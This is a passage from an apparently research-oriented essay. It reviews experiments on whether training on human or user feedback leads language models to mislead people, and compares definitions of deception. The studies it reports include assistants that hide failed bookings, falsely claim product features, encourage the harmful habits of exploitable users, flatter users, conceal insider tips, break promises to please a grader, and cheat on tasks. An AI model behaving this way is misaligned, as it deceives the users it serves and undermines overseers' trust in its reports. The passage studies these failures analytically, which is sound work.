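In a reply that Chandna and colleagues included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and describe the study as a *model organism*, an AI system that researchers set up with a known flaw to study the consequences. They wanted to imitate flawed supervision. A rater with little time cannot check every argument against a long article, and they consider a reward model that never sees the article a fair imitation of such a rater.

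They add that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do this. They still call the result unintended because they did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or reward deception directly, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A hurried rater resembles a reward model that can't see the story, and the readers in the experiment were hurried. But hiding the story from the policy takes away its chance to be right without imitating any weakness in raters. A developer who noticed this would normally fix it, because the model could not learn the task.

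The reply also fits poorly with the published paper, which calls its training pipeline standard and contrasts it with earlier experiments whose rewards were designed to be hacked. A probe that had caught a deliberately sabotaged model failed in this study, and the paper even treats that failure as a sign that unintended sophistry is different in kind. An appendix table lists the models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the text doesn't discuss this or mention the cuts. Other researchers accepted the paper's description. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, cites the result as an illusion of better performance inherent in standard training on human feedback.

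This dispute concerns how the models were trained, so it does not affect the human ratings. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, despite putting in at least as much effort. The claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces such models has lost most of its support. In the reading runs, the policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward could not distinguish it from wrong answers. The programming run is stronger evidence, but its reward was a pair of automatic tests chosen to resemble human checking, and only ten people judged the results.

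### When the model has the answer but the rater cannot check

Later experiments suggest that training can favour false answers simply because whoever gives the feedback can't check them, even when the model is able to answer correctly.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see a table of features for three products. The customer, played during training by a larger language model, could not see the table and had to ask, for instance, which television had 8K resolution. The customer then decided what to buy and rated the service before finding out whether the product met the requirement.

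The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, a product without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. As training went on, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real value fell below zero, so on average the customer would have done better to buy nothing.

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what information these assistants had about the cheapest product and counted how often they said it had the feature the customer wanted. The figures are for an assistant based on Llama 3.

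| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table does not specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct answer in its input, but training still multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16. This was somewhat less than the increase when the answer was missing, which was about 21 times.

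This is similar to the case of the agent whose log hides its failures. The customer gives a rating before seeing the fact that would expose the false claim, so the rating doesn't count against it. Training therefore makes false claims more common, though not necessarily better disguised.

Language models played both the customer who gave the feedback and the judge who classified the claims, so these results depend on how well the simulated customer resembles a real one. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, who used either an assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The first assistant's average rating was 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. The second assistant's average rating was 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards. The average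 real value of people's choices was −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second.

People had no way to detect the first assistant's false claims when they gave their first rating. But they rated the two assistants almost equally at that point, so there is little sign that they preferred the misleading one. The study also left out the untrained assistant, so it cannot show how much the training itself changed people's ratings or choices.

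The experiments' results are fairly consistent once we account for whether the model had the information it needed to answer correctly and whether the reward distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Experiment | Did the model have the information? | Could the reward tell? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, original | Seldom | No | Accuracy flat, raters accepted more wrong answers |
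| Programming, original | In about two thirds of cases or slightly more | Only on easy inputs | Accuracy nearly flat, raters accepted more wrong programs |
| Reading, corrected | Yes | Largely | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, no human test |
| Reading, story removed again | Seldom | No | Accuracy near chance, no human test |
| Shopping, feature absent | Yes | No | False claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% |

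The second condition seems to matter more. In the shopping experiment, the model had the information, but training still favoured false claims because they earned good ratings. This pattern comes from only a few experiments, all with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. But it suggests that fixing the truncation removes only part of the problem. Developers can easily raise the input limit, but feedback on difficult work often comes from people who cannot check it.

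No one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with the corrected reading model. That model still got 28% of questions wrong after training, and nobody has reported whether people catch those errors more or less often than the errors it made before training. Its false positive rate could have risen along with its accuracy, as in the earlier example where only the obvious errors disappear.

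## What changes when the feedback comes from users?

Users are in some ways easier to satisfy with a wrong answer than paid annotators are. They may believe a mistake in their own question, they often rate an answer before acting on it, and the model may have enough information about them to treat them differently from other people. In simulations, training on simulated user feedback produced an assistant that hid failed bookings from users. OpenAI also had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update that added users' ratings to the training reward. No one measured how many errors real users overlooked in either case.

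### How users differ from paid annotators

Paid annotators usually judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote. They follow written guidelines and rate everything in their batch. Users rate answers to their own questions, and only when they choose to. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot, often to end a conversation warmly.

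Like annotators, users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it. A user who runs a program the model wrote before rating it may judge it better than any annotator could. But a user who asks whether to leave a job will probably rate the advice long before seeing its consequences.

A chatbot's input may include a user's earlier messages, saved memories or profile, but it normally includes nothing about the annotator who will judge the answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that training on annotators' ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Training on users' ratings can teach it to exploit the weaknesses of a few people without changing the answers that everyone else gets.

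Developers still have good reasons to use this feedback. It costs them nothing, and it comes from the people the product is for.

### When the person who asks also judges

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt leads to more sycophantic reward models and policies than feedback from independent raters. They suggest that raters may prefer agreement either because they like supportive answers, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they like answers that match what they already think. If the second reason matters much, so does the choice of rater, because the author of a mistaken question usually believes the mistake and an independent rater may not.

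Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception. Given one answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it, they pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. When believers rate the answers to their own questions, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons, and the bias statistic B is about 0.85 if all pairs are alike. When a random sample of people rates the same answers, the agreeing answer wins only 38%, and B is about −0.49. Gentle training would make the model more sycophantic in the first case and less so in the second.

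Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and nobody seems to have published a direct test. An experimenter would need to show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then fit a reward model to each group's choices.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They looked for a preference for answers that agree with the user in three public datasets. A language model judged whether the claims in users' messages were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with those claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more than the alternative, minus how often it agreed less.

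| Claims in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which fits the conjecture. But the paid workers behind HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, also wrote their own prompts, and their preference for agreement with such claims was weak. The datasets also differ in their instructions to raters, their mix of claims and the models that wrote the answers, so who wrote the prompts may not explain the differences in preference.

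The overall preference for agreement was modest. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed equally. Agreement also did well on valid factual claims, where it is usually the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general, but they did not train one to test this.

### An assistant that hides failed bookings

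Williams and colleagues trained models using simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. The model being trained, a small one named Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to a sample of them, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model with KTO, a training method that needs only examples labelled good or bad, not comparisons between replies, and repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

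| Task | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking assistance | A booking fails where the user can't see it | Hide the failure |
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

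The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of these conversations, though it was fairly sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same direction, so the result does not depend on one small model.

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned such errors, and after training it mostly stopped mentioning them. Instead, it might say that the booking had gone through, or raise doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. It might also change the subject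 and ask for more details, as if it had never tried to book anything.

The false confirmation resembles the earlier example of an agent that discards its error messages. The user may discover the problem only at the theatre door, after the good rating has gone into the training data. The other two responses may contain nothing false, so a check for false statements could miss them. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant moved from lying towards talking users out of the booking.

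Williams and colleagues designed the task so that no user could see the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what training does when users miss an error, but it doesn't measure how often real users miss one.

### Why 2% of users can be enough

Most people who want help with a gambling habit would probably not give high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with a mixed population in which only some users were exploitable, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model's input included a short profile with clues about which kind of user it was talking to. One exploitable user's profile, for instance, described a tendency to follow suggestions without questioning them. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate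 advice.

The equation for the trained policy helps to explain why such a small group matters. It reweights the answers to each prompt separately, and the profile is part of the prompt. Suppose that encouragement raises an exploitable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If the model cannot tell users apart, encouragement changes the average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88

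and training makes it rarer. If the profile reveals who is exploitable, encouragement earns 3 extra points on those users' prompts, whether they are 2% of the population or half of it. In real training, a small group also supplies fewer examples to learn from, but in this experiment 2% supplied enough.

The model can learn to treat exploitable users differently even when their profile doesn't describe the weakness. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the difference. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

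This targeting would be hard to notice from average behaviour, because the model still treated 98% of users well and standard sycophancy benchmarks showed no change.

### Would real users give such feedback?

The experiments used simulated users, and parts of the setup were artificial. The booking tool failed every time. In the action-advice task, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave better ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. Every simulated conversation received a rating, while real users rarely leave one.

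Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is, and that even a small exploitable minority would be enough. Their reply is most convincing for the booking task, because sensible users can't see a hidden error either. For the therapy task, the argument still depends on some real people rewarding harmful encouragement often enough to affect training. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from human raters, but the problems later found in that study make it weaker support than it seemed in 2024.

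Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million messages from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would give a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone was more cheerful, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%.

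The model also started writing goodbyes too often. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Training raised the share of replies containing the word from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes wrote goodbye several times in a row.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone and style. The other two rewards may have made up for this, but Han and colleagues did not report whether false statements became more common or whether users noticed them. Their experiment supports the claim that training on real users' approval makes features that correlate with approval more common, but it did not test whether those features hide errors.

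### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar problem in ChatGPT. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the problem appearing, and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

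OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the flattering answer is behind by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, it is ahead by 0.2 points, even though each signal's scores are the same as before. Several small changes could together have this effect even if none would alone.

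Before the update launched, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

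The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

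In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block the launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to take testers' impressions more seriously and to let volunteers try some models early.

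In this case, users' approval was part of the training reward and then helped decide whether the trained model would be released. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the new reward signal, since both measured whether users liked the answers. A company that never trains on users' ratings could still favour flattering models if it chooses between candidate models by how much users like them.

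It is harder to say how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and has not published a comparison with the signal removed. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

The two accounts contain no evidence on whether people missed more errors, because OpenAI did not report how often users accepted false claims from the new model or the old one. The flattery itself was obvious enough for the company to act within days, partly because of what users told it. But people can notice that a model flatters them and still miss a particular mistake it has endorsed.

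### How sycophantic are models in late 2026?

Recent models differ widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, the best agreed inappropriately in 0.2% of its responses and the worst in 48%. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure everyday behaviour. None of the models tested is still among the latest.

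Giving the model a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to extra text. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised more personalisation as one of its remedies. Personalisation gives users more control, but these results suggest that it can also increase sycophancy.

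Figures from real conversations are rarer. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to an extract from Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. Users can seldom check answers on these two subjects, but the classifier measured only the model's behaviour, not what users noticed.

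Researchers disagree about whether language models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. But the Russian science writer Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study in which nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, while sycophancy had grown. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how sycophancy is tested. The benchmark syco-bench has four tests, including whether a model sides with the user against a friend and whether it plays along with delusions, and models' results on them are only weakly related.

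Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, and the results give some reason to doubt that users always want more flattery. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The difference was 59 points for the more sycophantic version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable.

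This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic advice, because their participants compared it with criticism, not with mildly sycophantic advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people like.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on a decision, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, which suggests that agreement can make people less likely to reconsider, even if they don't enjoy it more. But the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly strengthen people's leanings compared with no conversation at all. In these tasks, a chatbot that took the user's side still gave enough information to change some minds.

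## Is it deception if neither the developer nor the model intends it?

The answer depends on the definition of deception. Some definitions require only that a model regularly causes false beliefs, or that it has a habit that survived because it misled people. A model can meet these without intending anything. Others require the model to have an aim, which its answers alone can't establish, because a habit could produce the same answers.

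### Four explanations of one sentence

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a briefing on a town's bus service. The only source for passenger numbers is an unsigned blog post. In the middle of a fluent paragraph, the assistant writes that ridership rose 18% after the timetable changed, and most readers pass over the number without stopping. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The developer wanted this, perhaps because briefings with fewer caveats sell better.
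- The model aims at it. It registers that the figure is doubtful and words the sentence so that the reader won't check.
- The habit persists because it misled raters. Answers that buried doubtful figures won approval in training because raters overlooked the problem.
- The habit is a by-product. Raters liked flowing prose, caveats interrupt the flow, and so the doubtful figures lost their warnings.

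Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use the heart to illustrate the difference between a selected effect and a by-product. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

Giving every rater a list of the doubtful figures would separate the effect of misled raters from the effect of their taste in style. In the earlier example, an assertive tone earned 0.12 more approval, and training with β = 20 raised its share from 20% to 73%. Suppose 0.09 of this advantage came from errors that raters overlooked and 0.03 from a liking for the style. With the list, only the 0.03 would remain, and the share would reach just 31%. Most of the rise would therefore be due to misled raters, and the rest would be a by-product of their taste. Someone who sees only the finished model can't recover this split.

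### Deception as a pattern of false beliefs

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. They leave out intention because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. For judging risk, they think it matters more whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human.

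By this definition, the assistant deceives if it regularly buries doubtful figures, even if it does so only as a by-product of training, because that training optimised it for approval and not for truth. A single slip would not count. Lang and colleagues' "deceptive inflation" doesn't require intent either.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that the definition is useful for classifying risks but objects that it is too coarse to explain behaviour. Park and colleagues' examples include a poker program that bluffs and chatbots that repeat the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The program bluffs because misleading an opponent wins money, while a chatbot may repeat the myth only because it was common in its training text. A developer needs to know the cause to stop the behaviour, since more accurate training text might stop a chatbot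 from repeating the myth but would not stop the poker program from bluffing.

### Deception as intention

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal games, which are diagrams of who observes what, who decides what and who gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if three conditions hold:

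1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the claim.

Both "believes" and "intentionally" are defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another to bring that outcome about, so that it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

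Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, so it attacks if it sees a retreat.

An army that always defends, even when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. An honest army, which retreats when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so bluffing scores better. But if the enemy were certain never to attack, honesty would average 3 points and bluffing still only 2.9. The army would then switch to honesty, which shows that it bluffs to prevent an attack. When the army is weak, the enemy falsely believes it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

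The assistant can meet the third condition without having a view on the ridership figure, because the condition requires only that it not believe the figure. The second condition excludes a pure by-product. A rater who would still approve the briefing after learning that the figure is wrong doesn't "believe" the figure in this sense, because the rater's decision doesn't depend on it.

The condition about intention is harder to apply, because the result depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system that training adjusts, the test is what training would produce if approval were guaranteed. Confident prose would then earn no extra reward, so training would not favour it. On this reading, a habit that persists because it misled raters counts as intentional. If the agent is the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, the test is whether that model would write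 differently if approval were guaranteed, and we can't tell that from its training history.

This ambiguity is the most serious problem with applying the definition to language models. Even for a finished model, the answer may change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

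### Fireflies, vipers and confident answers

Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly presumably has no intentions about what a male believes. Philosophers have therefore looked for a criterion other than intention that distinguishes deception from error.

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that the sender's benefit could replace intention in defining deception. For him, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises that of a false one. A misinforming signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that the benefit matters because it reinforces the signal, so it is no accident that the receiver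 is misled. Reward also reinforces behaviour in training, whether or not it is good for the model in any deeper sense.

Fallis and Lewis agree with the general idea but argue that Skyrms's formula covers too much. They imagine a species with three equally common types of female: terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. The first two types send the same signal, which in effect means "I am terrestrial or amphibious". When an amphibious female sends it, the probability the male assigns to each of those types rises from 1/3 to 1/2. He takes her to the beach, where she gains 10 instead of 2 and he gains 8 instead of 10.

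Skyrms's formula counts this as deception because the male now thinks it more likely that she is terrestrial. But the signal is true, and it also makes the correct answer seem more likely. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, similarly objects to definitions that count useful but ambiguous information as deceptive. The problem also matters for language models, because an honest estimate that "ridership rose by 5% to 20%" makes some wrong figures seem more likely, along with the right one.

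Artiga and Paternotte don't require deception to benefit the sender or harm the receiver, since a white lie can leave the liar worse off and help the listener. In their account, something is deceptive if its *function* is to misinform and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, whether through natural selection or somebody's design. A monkey that gives an alarm call after mistaking something for a predator is not deceiving, since alarm calls exist because they have warned of predators.

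*Deception as Mimicry* (2023) describes deception as a kind of mimicry, in which a partial copy has the function of producing the same state in an observer as the original would, but with false content. The copy only has to be good enough for the observer. The spider-tailed viper's tail would not pass close inspection, but it looks enough like a spider to lure birds.

The programs in Wen and colleagues' study fit this description fairly well. A wrong program that passes a few easy tests resembles a correct one closely enough to convince a student who has ten minutes to check it. If training favoured such programs because students accepted them, misleading students is part of the programs' function.

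One objection is that a bird that has met many mimics learns only that it is facing "a spider or a viper's tail", which is true, so it has not been deceived. Fallis and Lewis raise this problem for the traditional definition of deception in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), and offer a new account of what signals mean to solve it. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the bird's state represents a spider and is therefore false, but their reply relies on a disputed theory of what animals represent. The dispute matters less here because raters are people and can have false beliefs.

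A bigger difficulty with applying the functional account to language models is that functions depend on history. Two models with identical parameters would behave identically, but if one acquired its confident prose by misleading raters and the other by accident, only the first would be deceptive on this account. The account explains why a habit exists, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave with a different kind of reader.

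The table shows whether the *model* deceives under each kind of definition, assuming that readers do end up with a false belief.

| Why the assistant buries the figure | Pattern of false beliefs | Intention | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wanted it | Yes, if regular | Not for that reason alone | Yes, by design |
| The model aims at it | Yes, if regular | Yes | Yes |
| It persists because it misled raters | Yes, if regular | Depends on what counts as the agent | Yes |
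| It is a by-product | Yes, if regular | No | No |

### Does the behaviour adapt to a new kind of rater?

A model with an aim, unlike one with a fixed habit, should adapt its behaviour to a new reader. If the user says that the original passenger counts are open on the desk, burying the figure no longer achieves anything. An assistant that was trying to avoid a check would then probably admit the doubt, while one with a habit of confident prose would keep writing that way.

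Shkolnikov tried something similar with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading agent that had acted on an inside tip and was asked whether it had received non-public information. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip than when the manager did. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

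The listener's knowledge affected the models' preferences, but a learned habit can also depend on who is listening. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged harmful behaviour in users who liked red, which requires only a learned association. Models could also have learned the habit from ordinary text, which contains many characters who hide things from people who don't know about them. A stronger test would use a kind of rater that was not in the model's training.

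Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They needed this contrast because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume users want the same thing.

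Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that it rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so most of the change was in the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

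This difference grew during training, and a fixed habit can't easily explain it. But the checkpoints had no safety training, the tasks involved code and the graders were automatic. The result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a grader's approval, but not whether ratings from people do the same.

### Does it appear only when the model represents the answer as wrong?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier work on ape language, holds that deception requires an agent to mislead while keeping an accurate picture of the truth. If the assistant writes with equal confidence about figures it treats as sound and figures it treats as doubtful, its confidence is probably a general habit of tone, but if it buries only the doubtful ones, it is using information about its own errors.

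Even that would not prove an aim, because training could link the increasingly assertive model's tone to an internal sign of error just by rewarding assertive mistakes. This test can therefore count against an informed aim but can't establish one.

Researchers also can't find out what the model represented by asking it later. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were then asked which one they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because nothing had fixed a choice beforehand. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. A model that "admits" it knew the ridership figure was doubtful may likewise have formed that judgement only when asked.

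A single false answer is weak evidence too, because models usually pick their words partly at random. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the model sometimes gave a false answer even when it had assigned the true one a higher probability.

### Does it stop when it no longer pays?

Retraining with careful raters would tend to remove the behaviour whether it was a habit or served an aim, so it can't distinguish the two. To do that, researchers have to change what the behaviour achieves, without further training, and check whether the model responds at once.

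In Shkolnikov's trading scenario, an instruction to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits. It also raised the preference by 3 points when concealment lost money, where a model pursuing profit should have concealed less. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. This looks more like a habit that comes with the role of a profit-seeking trader than a pursuit of profit, although the smaller increases when concealment lost money suggest some sensitivity to the payoff. The evidence is weak because the comparison was exploratory and the results of checks on whether the models understood the payoffs fell below the required standard.

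Studies of cheating on automated tasks also give mixed evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that agents cheat deliberately, because they acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning and because an agent that has cheated once almost always cheats again. But a habit would also produce this repetition, and each act of cheating becomes part of the text the model continues from.

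*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found that agents ignored them in 42.9% of runs. The same agent might cheat on one task but not on another with an identical structure. Yet six of the seven agents showed awareness of cheating in at least 88% of the runs in which they cheated. An agent can apparently recognise that it is cheating without pursuing cheating consistently.

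### What models write about their reasons

Williams and colleagues looked for intent in the reasoning of a model trained on simulated therapy conversations in which 10% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. After training, they let the model reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. They also gave otherwise identical users different profiles, to compare how the model reasoned about an exploitable user and about someone else.

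The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even in situations designed to make that difficult to argue. Sometimes it misread the situation to do so. Quite often it was willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful motives and didn't mention the user's well-being.

The willingness to manipulate in these traces would be evidence of intent if the traces showed how the model reached its replies, but they may not. Training rewarded only the replies and didn't use a scratchpad, so the model could already produce the harmful replies without first writing reasons for them. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. They suggest that the justifications the model gives to users may have carried over to the scratchpad.

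Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, because other research has found that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. When confronted about its tailored advice, their model tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" to the tailoring. These admissions are no more reliable than its written reasoning, because the question could have prompted them.

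For the same reasons, a model's kind explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, and neither does written reasoning that never mentions it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A better test of the therapy model than reading its reasons would be to convince it that its advice harms this user and see whether the advice changes, as it should if the model is aiming at the user's well-being.

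### Can selection for a habit also produce an aim?

Selection can produce misleading behaviour with or without an intention to mislead. Evolution gave fireflies a misleading flash, and it gave people the ability to plan a lie. We can't tell from Price's equation which one selection will produce. Reward depends only on the answer, so a model that aims to mislead gets no more reward than one whose habits lead to the same answers.

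The argument for an aim is that habits and aims lead to different answers when graders vary. One confident style works on every grader if they all have the same blind spot. But if some check numbers, others run tests and others reward brevity, a model that works out what each grader wants will score higher than one with a single style. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect longer training across many environments to make models more likely to pursue the grader's approval. Their o3 results fit this, as does an experiment with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

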